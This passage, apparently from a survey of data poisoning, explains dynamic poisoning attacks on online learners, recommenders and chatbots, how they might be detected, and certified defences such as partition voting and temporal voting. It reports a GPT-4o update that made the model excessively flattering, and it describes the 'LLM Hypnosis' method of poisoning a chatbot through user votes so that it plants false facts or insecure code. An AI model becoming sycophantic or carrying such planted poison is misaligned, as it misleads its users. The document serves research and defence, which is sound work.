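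In the semi-online experiments, the attacker tried to turn the classifier into its exact opposite by adding 80 to 200 examples. The four tasks were classifying tumours, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of bags and sandals. The length filter was the weakest, as the proof suggests. The slab filter had the widest range of settings at which no attack can succeed, and could still keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

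Koh and colleagues had got past the slab filter, but their filter computed its averages from poisoned data, whereas Wang and colleagues computed theirs from a clean set that the attacker could not alter. The attacker in Koh and colleagues' work also didn't need to reverse the classifier, which is what the slab filter is good at preventing. The attack they designed for fixed datasets worked poorly on the stream because it did not account for the order of the data.

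For the fully online attacker, who supplied 10% of the stream, the result depended on how hard the task was. In the first of two constructed examples, every input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. One clean example is enough to learn the task, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

In the second case, there are 10,000 dimensions, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. A clean example moves its own weight by at most 1, so on average each weight gains at most 0.0001 per clean example. A poisoned example of the same length can point in all 10,000 directions and push every weight the wrong way by up to 0.01. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the poisoned examples can push each weight back by up to 0.001 per clean example, ten times the maximum average gain. Wang and colleagues prove that the attacker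 can almost certainly make the model wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples.

The experiments followed the same pattern. The tumour data had only nine dimensions, and the model quickly recovered from the poison. On film reviews, where learning is harder, the attack could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. The slab filter worked best on all four tasks. Filters generally did best when they kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter filters removed too much of the data the model needed.

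### What watching the learner is worth

These experiments don't show how much the attacker gains by reacting, because the two attackers differ in other ways as well. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, made the comparison directly. Their attacker changes only labels, and can shift them part of the way towards false values. Larger shifts cost more, so the attacker has to balance the size of the changes against their effect. The study compares four strategies:

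- A constant attacker shifts all labels by the same fraction throughout.
- A greedy attacker looks at the current model and the current batch, and chooses the shift that pays off best after the next training step.
- A third attacker learns a strategy by reinforcement learning.
- A "clairvoyant" attacker knows all future data.

In simulations, the constant attacker did worst and the clairvoyant one best. The greedy attacker looked only one step ahead but came very close to the clairvoyant one, so for a dynamic attacker, seeing the current model can be almost as good as knowing the future. The reinforcement learner needed much more data and computing power because it had to discover how the model learns.

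The mathematics shows when watching is worth the trouble. Let *d* measure how far the attacker has moved the model, from 0 for a model that has learned the true labels to 1 for one that has learned the false ones. Let *C* be the cost of shifting labels and *P* the number of examples in a batch. For a linear model, the greedy attacker's average result settles at

*d* = 1 / (1 + *C* · *P*/(*P* + 2))

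With *C* = 1, this gives *d* = 0.75 for batches of one example, 0.55 for batches of ten, and 0.5 for very large batches. A large batch averages out the random variation between examples, which leaves the attacker little to react to. In the limit, the best shift is constant, so a constant attacker could do just as well. The greedy attacker can avoid this loss by choosing a separate shift for every example, which brings *d* back to 0.75 for any batch size.

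The same formula explains a sudden collapse that Margiotta and colleagues observed. If the false labels are the exact opposite of the true ones, the model's answers change sign when *d* passes 0.5. With very large batches, the model classifies everything correctly when *C* is slightly above 1 and everything incorrectly when *C* is slightly below 1. Accuracy on real pictures also fell steeply past a critical point, though less abruptly. An operator who sees no loss of accuracy therefore can't conclude that an attack is far from succeeding.

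An attacker who can change only some of the data is much weaker. With very large batches, the effective cost rises from *C* to *C*/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of examples the attacker can change. If *C* = 1 and the attacker can change a tenth of the labels, *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The study included no defences, so it measures how useful adaptation is but not how easy it would be to detect.

### Batches that prepare a model for a later one

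A greedy attacker who lowers accuracy at every step has an obvious weakness, which is that the operator may notice and stop the training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that avoids this by separating the preparation from the damage. A long series of poisoned batches leaves accuracy nearly unchanged but makes the model extremely sensitive to one later batch. When that batch arrives, a single training step ruins the model. (Pang and colleagues call it the "trigger batch", but it has nothing to do with the trigger of a backdoor, since the damage happens in training and affects ordinary inputs.)

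The idea rests on a simple approximation. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the final batch, *h* the gradient of the loss on ordinary test data, and *β* the learning rate. Training on the final batch changes the test loss by about

−*β* (*h* · *g*)

Normally both gradients point in a similar direction, so their product is positive and the loss falls. This is why training on one batch helps with other data. During the preparation, the attacker looks for small changes to the incoming data that move the model to a point where *h* and *g* have opposite directions. The final batch then raises the test loss, even if the attacker hasn't altered it. At every step, the attacker must also keep the poisoned gradient close to the clean one so that accuracy stays high until then.

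In the best-known result, Pang and colleagues trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 20,000 steps, reaching 83.4% accuracy. After 1,000 steps of preparation, accuracy was still 82.1%, but one step on a clean batch then reduced it to 27.7%. A single poisoned batch without any preparation reduced accuracy only to 72.1%.

These figures come from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker could write model updates directly, without finding pictures that would produce them. In NIST's terms, this attack is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning.

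The effect was much smaller when the attacker could only alter pictures. The final step lowered accuracy by about 11 points when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255, and by about 12 points with somewhat larger changes. With either limit, a single poisoned batch without preparation lowered accuracy by less than three points. The attacker usually altered every picture during the preparation, but these pictures made up less than 5% of all the training data. In a test where the attacker altered only a tenth of the pictures, the final step still lowered accuracy by about six points.

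Four anomaly detectors, which score how unusual a picture's features are, gave the attack's preparatory pictures more normal scores than pictures from an ordinary poisoning attack. Clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set limit, was less effective against this attack than against a single poisoned batch. The table shows accuracy after the final step in the federated simulation.

| Limit on the length of an update | One poisoned batch | Preparation, then a clean batch |
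|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

A tight limit stops almost all of the damage from both attacks, but it also slows ordinary learning, which is a serious drawback in a system that retrains to keep up with new data.

### Comparing the current model with an older one

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, found that an attack's adaptation to the model can make it easier to detect. The attacker fits each poisoned picture to the current model, so an older version tends to produce a different output for that picture. The developer can therefore run each incoming picture through both versions and measure how much their outputs differ, a measure Zhu and colleagues call "memorization discrepancy".

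Clean pictures also produce some disagreement, because the model has changed since the older version, but poisoned ones usually produce more. In one network, the average disagreement with a version from four epochs earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data) was 0.43 for clean pictures and 0.73 for poisoned ones. With a version from 28 epochs earlier, the averages were 0.73 and 4.02. The result depends heavily on the age of the older version. In a second network, poisoned pictures produced less disagreement than clean ones at four epochs, and clearly more only at 28.

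The defence built on this measure adjusts the pixels of suspicious pictures instead of deleting them. It moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, which should undo some of the attacker's changes, and stops when the disagreement falls below a threshold. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for a model that started with an accuracy of 86.3%. Adversarial training makes similar corrections but applies them to every picture.

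| Defence | After 100 clean batches | Poisoned, before the final batch | Poisoned, after the final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Correction guided by the older model | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The new defence did best under attack, but clipping did nearly as well and was slightly better on clean data. Results on two other image datasets were similar, with the new defence's lead over clipping after the final batch ranging from half a point to less than two points. Because the measure improves protection only slightly, it is more interesting as evidence that adaptation leaves a trace.

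In the undefended run, accuracy had dropped by more than ten points before the final batch, so an operator who watched it closely would probably have noticed. The attack seems harder to hide than it appeared from the original figures, at least when the attacker has to use images.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the measure and so limits how much the two versions of the model disagree. This attacker can avoid detection, but only by giving up most of the damage. Without the limit, the final step reduced an undefended model's accuracy by 30 points. As the limit tightened, the loss fell to 21, 11 and finally 5 points.

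### Learning from a recommender's responses

The attackers described so far could see the model's parameters. Someone trying to manipulate a shopping site can't see them, but can open fake accounts and watch what the site recommends. Song, Li and colleagues (2020) built *PoisonRec* for this situation, to make a recommender show certain target items as often as possible.

Each of the attacker's fake accounts clicks on a series of items. The recommender updates on these clicks, and the attacker then counts how often the target items appear in its recommendations. The attacker uses this count as a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes the series of clicks that led to many recommendations more likely in the next round. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the site uses or what its real customers have clicked on.

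A large catalogue makes this hard because the attacker has tens of thousands of options at every click, and most are useless. Song and colleagues arrange the items as the leaves of a binary tree and let the program choose between two branches at a time. In a balanced tree, 16 such choices are enough to pick one of 65,536 items. The first choice separates the target items from all the others, which helps the program early on.

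Song and colleagues tested the method on eight recommendation algorithms and four real datasets, and report that it found effective attacks on a variety of systems. A fixed pattern of clicks would do less well because the best pattern depends on how the site chooses its recommendations. If a site recommends whatever is most popular, the fake accounts should click on the target item repeatedly. If it recommends items that people view together, they should alternate between the target and popular items. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of site it is can find out by trying both patterns.

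However, the researchers attacked recommenders they ran themselves, where failed attempts had no consequences. On a real site, every round takes time, and the clicks from failed attempts stay in the site's records. An attacker who tries hundreds of strategies gives the operator hundreds of strange click histories to examine, many from before the attack worked.

### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Many chatbots also let users mark answers as good or bad, and a developer can use these votes in later training, much like the preferences used in DPO. An ordinary user can't write the model's training text by voting, so the votes seem to offer only a limited way to poison the model.

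Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker can poison a model by voting on its answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two answers, one of which contains the false claim or harmful behaviour, then votes for that answer if the model gives it and against the other if it doesn't. After the developer trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give the poisoned answer to other users, whose prompts contain nothing malicious. In their experiments, they taught models facts about things that didn't exist, made them write code with security flaws, and planted false financial news.

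In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a training signal based on users' votes, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests before release. Nobody was attacking the model, and millions of honest votes are very different from one person's malicious ones, but the incident shows that votes can affect a widely used model and that ordinary testing can miss the side effects.

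Such an attack can be more dynamic when the developer retrains more often. The attacker reads each answer before voting on it, and so reacts somewhat to the model from the start. But if the developer collects votes for three months and then trains once, the attacker learns only after three months whether the poison worked. A recommender that updates every hour gives the attacker about 2,000 rounds of feedback in the same period.

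The attack by Hilel and colleagues also has a fixed pattern. The attacker has to put the poisoned answer into the prompt many times, since the model wouldn't otherwise produce it, and then vote consistently for the same claim. A developer could search for prompts that supply the answer, or limit how much any one account can contribute. Such a limit works like the one on the attacker's share of traffic in the detector example, and it doesn't require the developer to recognize the poison. An attacker can respond by opening more accounts, rewording the prompts and spreading out the votes.

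### Whether adaptation exposes the attacker

Zhao and colleagues say in their survey that dynamic attacks are harder to detect than static ones, but there is also a case for the opposite. A static attacker needs access to the data only once, while a dynamic attacker has to keep coming back. Each visit gives the operator another chance to close an account or block a source. The attack also changes over time, and a defender who keeps records can look for those changes.

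In the drifting detector, for example, no single poisoned point is suspicious, because each lies within the accepted distance, but all of them lie on the same side. In the example with replacement, 2,000 poisoned points move the mean by 2*r*. If 2,000 honest points fell randomly on either side, even at the full distance *r*, they would typically move it by no more than √2,000 · *r*/1,000, or about 0.045*r*. An operator who plots the mean over time would see a drift more than 40 times as large as chance would typically produce, but would miss it by checking only whether the current detector accepts the current point.

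Gradual poisoning is hard to detect because legitimate data also drift. Network traffic grows, spammers change their wording and customers lose interest in old products. The boiling frog attack, which slowly increases the poisoned traffic, works because gradual growth in traffic is normal. If the attacker keeps the drift no faster than ordinary growth, the record of past data no longer helps to detect the attack, but the attack takes longer and may succeed too late to be useful.

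Shuai, Tan and colleagues (2024) argue most explicitly, in *PoisonCatcher*, that attackers can't keep their behaviour stable. They consider factory sensors that add random noise to their readings to protect privacy. The noise makes individual false readings very hard to recognize, so PoisonCatcher uses averages over many devices and days. To stay hidden, an attacker has to keep the false readings close to normal and change them slowly. When conditions in the factory change, the attacker can't adjust quickly without risking detection. Shuai and colleagues conclude that real attacks will show jumps or excess variation over time.

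PoisonCatcher uses three detectors. The first checks whether the average of each measured quantity stays within its historical range. The second checks whether quantities that normally rise and fall together still do. The third examines how the deviations found by the first two vary from day to day.

The first two did poorly on their own. Against an attack that falsified the sensors' inputs, the first detector scored below 0.25 out of 1 when the attacker controlled less than a quarter of the devices. The second failed completely on quantities that take only a few values. Adding the third raised the score against the same attack, with 3% of devices poisoned, to about 95% on half of the quantities and about 76% on the rest. This supports the idea that changes in a poison over time can be easier to detect than the poison itself.

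Shuai and colleagues report F2 scores above 90.7% for identifying the poisoned data. The F2 score gives more weight to finding the poison than to avoiding false alarms. A system that found 98% of the poison would score 90.7% if 30% of its alarms were false.

This result has several limitations. Shuai and colleagues tested the system on weather records from 56 countries instead of factory data, and the system needs a history known to be clean. More importantly, the simulated attackers didn't observe the system and respond to it. Two of the three attacks used random values, which would vary from day to day whatever the attacker intended. The experiment therefore shows that unstable poison is detectable, but not that a careful dynamic attacker's poison has to be unstable.

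The argument also has a gap that affects the comparison with static poisoning. An attacker who adds the same small error to the same sensors every day fully satisfies the rule about slow changes, because the error never changes. Such an attacker can't respond to new conditions, but may not need to. A detector that looks for variation over time should be less likely to catch this fixed poison than a changing one.

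Other experiments suggest that adaptation mainly helps the attacker. In Margiotta and colleagues' study, the greedy attacker achieved a better balance between damage and the size of the changes than the constant one, so a screen should have less to detect for the same amount of damage. Pang and colleagues used their knowledge of the current model to keep accuracy steady and make the poisoned pictures look less unusual. A static attacker would have had to guess how the model would change over those 1,000 steps.

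The comparison with older models is the clearest evidence that dynamic poisons can be easier to detect than static ones, because it detects the adaptation itself. A picture fitted to today's model stands out when it is run through last month's model, and when the attacker hid this difference, the attack lost most of its effect. A static poison prepared before training isn't fitted to any particular stage in the same way, so this method might miss it.

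Whether a dynamic attack is easier to detect therefore depends largely on which models and data the operator keeps. An operator who stores only the current model and today's data loses the evidence of earlier poisoning. One who also keeps old models, dated records of who sent what, and data from before the attack can look for drift, sudden changes of strategy, and poison fitted to one version of the model. Dated records can also support defences other than detection. For some online learners, the operator can calculate how much harm an undetected dynamic attacker could do.

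## Guarantees that do not depend on spotting the poison

A developer who can't find the poison may still be able to prove that a limited amount of it does no harm. Such a proof, called a certificate, might guarantee that no attacker who adds up to nine training examples can change a particular prediction. It holds whether the poison has a fixed trigger, a varying trigger or none. But getting a certificate usually means accepting a less accurate model or more computing time, and it's only useful if the attacker stays within the assumed limit.

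### One vote per poisoned example

The simplest certificates come from voting. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every new input. A poisoned example can then affect only the model trained on its part.

For this to work, adding an example must not move any other example to a different part. Levine and Feizi therefore compute each example's part from the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the part. They also sort the examples in each part and fix the random choices in training, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

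Suppose that eight of eleven models classify a picture as a stop sign and three as a speed-limit sign. Two poisoned examples can change at most two votes, which leaves a majority of 6 to 5 for the stop sign. A third could reverse the result, so the certificate for this picture is two. In general,

certified number = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

where the runner-up gets an extra vote if it would win a tie. The number counts additions and removals. Altering an existing example counts as both, since the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

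The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like or how much the attacker knows. It also applies to an input with a backdoor trigger, but it guarantees only that the poisoned models give the same answer as unpoisoned ones would. If a sticker on a stop sign makes even the unpoisoned models misclassify the sign, the certificate doesn't help.

The table shows how much poison the method provably tolerates for at least half of the test images.

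| Dataset | Images added or removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 9 | over 300 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 20 | 176 |

The numbers for label flips are higher because Levine and Feizi use a different version of the method for them. An attacker who can change only labels can't tamper with the pictures, so every model can learn from all the pictures while using only the labels from its own part of the data.

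Tolerating more than 500 added images requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and therefore more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits. That is enough to recognize many digits, but photographs are much harder. On CIFAR-10, nine images are 0.018% of the training set, while the backdoor attacks that Tran and colleagues screened used 250 or 500. Those attacks might fail against the vote, but this certificate doesn't guarantee that for a typical image.

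*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that such a trade-off is unavoidable. It conjectures that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to classify an input correctly, no method can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of size *N*. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of this limit. For example, a developer with 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 500 can train 100 models, whose vote can tolerate at most 50 poisoned examples.

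If the conjecture is right, a larger training set should allow a model to tolerate more poison. Souly and colleagues found no such benefit in ordinary language-model training, where 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tried. Voting could in principle provide it. With 1,000 models, 250 poisoned documents could change at most 250 votes, so they couldn't overturn any choice of next word that had more than 750 votes. But splitting the 260 billion tokens of the largest training set among 1,000 models leaves each with 260 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, while the full set is enough for one with 13 billion.

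### How many flips it takes to change a vote

Levine and Feizi assume that one poisoned example is always enough to change a model's vote. This is often too pessimistic, especially for label flips. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips it would take to change each model's vote, and then the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. If each model in the stop-sign example needed 20 flips to change its vote, the attacker would need 60 to change three votes, so the certificate would rise from 2 to 59.

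The calculation is possible because extremely wide neural networks behave like simpler models that predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. In the simplest case, each label contributes a fixed amount to the prediction, so with two classes the attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most until the prediction changes. The developer can count how many flips this takes.

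Using many partitions may not strengthen the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate among correctly classified images fell from 219 flips with ten partitions to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with twelve partitions to 82 with 1,200. These models used strong regularization, which already makes a single model hard to influence. With very weak regularization, adding partitions helped at first.

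In another test on CIFAR-10, a single model trained on all the data still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi could certify none beyond 500. The new method doesn't give larger certificates in every respect, though, since Levine and Feizi certified over 300 flips for at least half of the test images, using different models. The new certificates are also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they don't cover an attacker who changes the images, as BadNets does.

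### Random samples and noise

A developer can also train each model on a random sample and add random noise to the examples to mask small alterations. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, calculate certificates for combinations of these methods, including cases where the attacker also alters the test input.

Suppose that 2% of the training set is poisoned and each model trains on 50 random examples. On average a model gets one poisoned example, and only about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) get none. If one poisoned example could always change a model's vote, the attacker might control the other 64%, and no guarantee would be possible. With noise, a model trained on a slightly altered picture behaves much as it would have with the original, so the attacker can't be sure of controlling all of those votes.

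Rose and Oprea tested this against clean-label backdoors on a version of MNIST with only 1s and 7s. With 2% of the training data poisoned, they could guarantee over 45% accuracy. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set, without sampling, gave no useful guarantee once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

This is a large improvement over the older method, but 45% is a low guarantee for two classes. A program that always answers "1" would be right about half the time, however the training data was poisoned. The attacker was also tightly restricted. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white uses up the allowance for a picture, so the certificate wouldn't cover a visible sticker. The method requires a lot of computation, since the MNIST experiments used 10,000 models.

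### Bounding an attacker who watches the learner

Partition voting also works against a dynamic attacker, because its proof covers every possible choice of poisoned examples. But the limit applies to all the poison in the training set. If a system keeps its old data and retrains every week, an attacker who adds one example a week will pass a limit of nine in the tenth week.

Bose and colleagues instead limit the attacker's share of the incoming data. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned example with a fixed probability *ε*, and an honest one otherwise. The attacker knows everything the learner has done so far and can choose any example within a permitted range. Bose and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. It has four parts:

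- The state is the learner's current parameters, *θ*.
- The action is the poisoned example *z* that the attacker has ready for the next step.
- The transition is the training step, which turns *θ* into new parameters *θ*′, using *z* with probability *ε* and an honest example otherwise.
- The reward is the damage *ℓ*(*θ*), such as the model's error on a set of test inputs.

The attacker wants the highest possible average damage over the long run. Trying out every strategy is impossible, but Theorem 1 in the paper gives a limit that no strategy can exceed. The developer picks any function *λ* of the parameters and computes

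*B* = the maximum, over all *θ* and *z*, of *ℓ*(*θ*) + E[*λ*(*θ*′)] − *λ*(*θ*)

where E is the average over the randomness of the next step. The long-run average damage is then at most *B*.

One way to see this is to treat *λ*(*θ*) as a measure of how well placed the attacker is to do damage later. By the definition of *B*, the damage at each step plus the expected change in *λ* is at most *B*. Over *T* steps, the changes in *λ* add up to its final value minus its initial value, so

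total damage ≤ *T* · *B* + initial *λ* − expected final *λ*

Dividing by *T* leaves *B* plus a remainder that vanishes over time, as long as *λ* stays bounded. A long, quiet preparation, like the one in Pang and colleagues' attack, can't get around this limit because it has to increase *λ* first. Every choice of *λ* gives a valid limit, but a poor choice makes the limit too high to be useful.

### What regularization costs

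The learner that estimates an average makes this concrete. With the optional term that pulls the estimate towards zero, its update rule is

new estimate = (1 − *η* − *ηs*) × old estimate + *η* × new number

where *η* is the learning rate and *s* the strength of the regularization. In the long run, the average estimate *m* stops changing, so *m* = (1 − *η* − *ηs*) · *m* + *η* × (average incoming number). Solving for *m* gives

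*m* = average incoming number / (1 + *s*)

Suppose the honest numbers average 0, and an attacker supplies 5% of the data and can send numbers up to 10. If the attacker always sends 10, the average of all the data is 0.5. The table shows how regularization changes the estimate under this attack, and how it changes the estimate when nobody attacks and the true average is 2.

| *s* | Estimate with poison (true average 0) | Estimate without poison (true average 2) |
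|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Setting *s* to 1 halves the effect of the poison, from 0.5 to 0.25, but it introduces an error of 1 when the true average is 2. Regularization works here by making the learner respond less to all data, clean or poisoned. It is a good defence only if the developer has reason to expect an average near zero.

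An attacker who watches the learner might seem able to do better than one who always sends 10. Theorem 1 shows that this is impossible if the aim is to push the estimate as high as possible. The damage is then *ℓ*(*θ*) = *θ*, and a good choice is *λ*(*θ*) = *θ*/(*η*(1 + *s*)). With this choice, every term containing *θ* cancels, which leaves

0.05 · *z* / (1 + *s*)

Since *z* is at most 10, the average estimate can't exceed 0.5/(1 + *s*). The constant poison reaches this limit, so a static attacker does as well as a dynamic one for this aim.

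Watching the estimate can help an attacker who has a different aim. Bose and colleagues use the squared error, which counts deviations in both directions. If the honest numbers are symmetric around zero and the attacker can send anything from −10 to 10, the attacker does best by pushing the estimate further in whichever direction it already leans. An attacker who can't see the estimate doesn't know which direction that is.

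### Testing the certificate

Bose and colleagues choose the learner's settings using related tasks for which they have data. They look for settings that minimize the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certificate, averaged over these tasks. The multiple sets how much performance the developer will give up for protection.

They first estimated averages in 20 dimensions, defending with random noise in the update instead of regularization. They chose the noise on ten distributions, tested it on 50 others, and reported a much lower error under attack than with no defence. This is surprising because noise that is independent of the data and averages zero should increase the squared error of such a learner, and it can't reduce the damage from an attacker who always chooses the best attack. The improvement probably depends on the details of the simulated attack.

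The next experiments trained linear classifiers to tell apart two classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10. On MNIST, for example, the settings were chosen using pairs of digits such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, and then tested on 1 and 7. The attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data and tried three attacks: one large step towards more damaging inputs, several small steps, and flipped labels. The damage was consistently below the certified limit. A correct certificate guarantees this, so the more useful result is how far below the limit these attacks fell.

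The last experiment used HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings for chatbot answers. The learner predicted how helpful or correct a person would find an answer. Developers use this kind of prediction to train chatbots on human feedback. Learners with poorly chosen settings had worse certificates and were more vulnerable to the attacks, so a developer could use the certificate to reject such settings before deployment.

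So far, Bose and colleagues can calculate useful bounds only for estimating averages and for linear models. The predictor for chatbot answers was also linear, using representations from an already trained network. The bound covers only the long-run average, so a model could have a low average error and still fail completely on one day in a hundred. The bound also assumes that the attacker's share stays the same, but an attacker with many fake accounts may be able to increase that share.

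### Limiting how long an attack lasts

An attacker can often publish more pages or open more accounts cheaply, so assuming a limit on the amount of poison may be unrealistic. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes limiting the attack's timing instead, using two measures. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attacker poisons data from March to May and collection ends in December, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three, counting the first and last months.

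Their defence uses a different kind of vote. Every month, the developer trains only one new model, on the most recent *n* months of data, and the latest *k* models vote. An attack that lasts *t* months can affect at most *t* + *n* − 1 models, because the last poisoned month remains in the training data of the next *n* − 1 models.

Suppose that 24 models vote and each trains on three months of data. An attack lasting four months can affect at most six of them. If a prediction wins by 19 votes to 5, the attacker can reduce the lead to 13 to 11 but can't reverse it, however many examples they poison. If the developer knows instead that the attack began no more than four months before data collection ended, it can have affected only the latest four models, and the worst result is 15 to 9.

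To test such defences, Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published over 71 months and sorted into 41 categories. The model must predict the category of each new headline using only headlines from earlier months. Testing starts after the first 36 months and covers 91,329 headlines. They used the benchmark to check their voting method, which they present as a baseline for later work.

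The headlines also show a drawback of voting over time. Most categories appear in only some of the months, and a model can't vote for a category introduced after it was trained. Including more old models protects against longer attacks but makes the vote more out of date. An attacker could also poison the data slowly for two years, as in the boiling frog attack, and affect all 24 models.

The guarantee also requires that attackers cannot backdate data. It still holds if they choose when to post, or even block someone's upload and submit it again later. This is a reasonable assumption if a company records when its own users submit data, but much less so for a scraped web page, whose owner can put any date on it. If the developer trusts the original date of a page that has since changed, as in split-view poisoning, the poison could affect every model in the vote.

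The developer could use the date of its own first download instead. An attacker can't forge that, but if the developer downloads the whole collection in one month, every page gets the same date and the method has no separate periods to compare.

Wang and Feizi's guarantee also covers an attacker who reacts to the models, provided that the honest data stay the same. That condition may not hold on a shopping site. If poisoned recommendations change what real customers click on, those clicks become part of the training data and can prolong the attack's effect after it ends.

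### Does it help to hide the data?

Some static attackers can see the data before choosing the poison, and others cannot. Blanc and Valiant (2026) study how much this matters in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, revised from a 2024 paper. Their "oblivious" attacker changes the data source before the learner samples from it, for example by replacing 5% of the source. Their "adaptive" attacker sees the sample first and then replaces up to 5% of its examples. Both know how the learner works.

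Blanc and Valiant prove that the adaptive attacker loses nearly all of this advantage if the learner collects more data and uses only a random part of it. Suppose an algorithm works on *n* examples despite an oblivious attacker. The developer collects *m* examples, lets the adaptive attacker corrupt them, picks *n* at random, and runs the same algorithm on those. The best chance of making the algorithm fail then differs by at most *ε* between the two attackers if

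*m* = O(*n*⁴ (ln *d*)² / *ε*⁴)

Here *ε* is an error tolerance, not the share of poison, and *d* is the number of values the attacker can give any one example, including its original value. If the attacker can only flip labels in a two-class task, *d* is 2. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

A sample made of coin flips illustrates the proof. Suppose the attacker may change half the flips. The adaptive attacker looks at the sample and makes it all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes, so any two flips the learner picks will match. An oblivious attacker can show the learner exactly the same thing by choosing at random, in advance, between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. A single biased coin wouldn't guarantee matching flips unless it always landed the same way.

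Blanc and Valiant show that after random subsampling, every adaptive attack looks almost the same as a random choice among oblivious ones. At least one of those oblivious attacks must work as well as their average, so the adaptive attacker can't do much better than the best oblivious attacker.

The formula requires too much data to use directly. With *n* = 1,000, *ε* = 0.1 and *d* = 2, it gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, before accounting for the unknown constant. Much less data may be enough in practice, and Blanc and Valiant suggest that developers try subsampling even if they aren't sure what kind of attacker they face.

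Some increase in sample size is unavoidable, however. Suppose a learner wants to estimate how many equally likely items a source contains. With a million items, repeats become common after a few thousand draws, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. The learner can use these repeats to estimate the number of items, even if an oblivious attacker removes half of the source. An adaptive attacker who can remove half of the sample deletes the repeats, and the learner then needs a number of draws proportional to the number of items.

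Blanc and Valiant also cite a result by Canonne and colleagues on testing whether normally distributed data have an average of zero. If *n* examples are enough against an oblivious attacker who adds data, an adaptive attacker can raise the requirement to roughly *n*^(4/3). Later work found a task with infinitely many possible values for which a finite sample is enough against the oblivious attacker, but no finite sample is enough against the adaptive one. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound is finite only when *d* is finite.

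Subsampling can't make a vulnerable algorithm safe. If 1% of the data is poisoned, about 1% of a random sample will be too, and a network that learns a backdoor at that rate may still learn it. Where the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a smaller sample might stop the attack. A random tenth of the corpus would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, but the developer would have to discard nine tenths of the text.

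The theorem extends to an attacker who chooses each poisoned example after seeing all the earlier ones. This resembles dynamic poisoning, except that the learner waits until all *m* examples have arrived and then picks *n* at random, so the attacker can't know in advance which ones will be used. An online learner updates as the data arrive, so a dynamic attacker can see the effect of each poisoned example before choosing the next. The order of the data also affects an online learner but not random selection, and the attacker can do damage throughout training instead of only at the end.

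A company that collects data for three months and then trains once on a random part of it is closer to the theorem's setting. The theorem then limits what an attacker gains by seeing those three months of data, but not what the attacker gains by studying the released model before preparing poison for the next three months, because both kinds of attacker in the theorem have the same knowledge of the learner.
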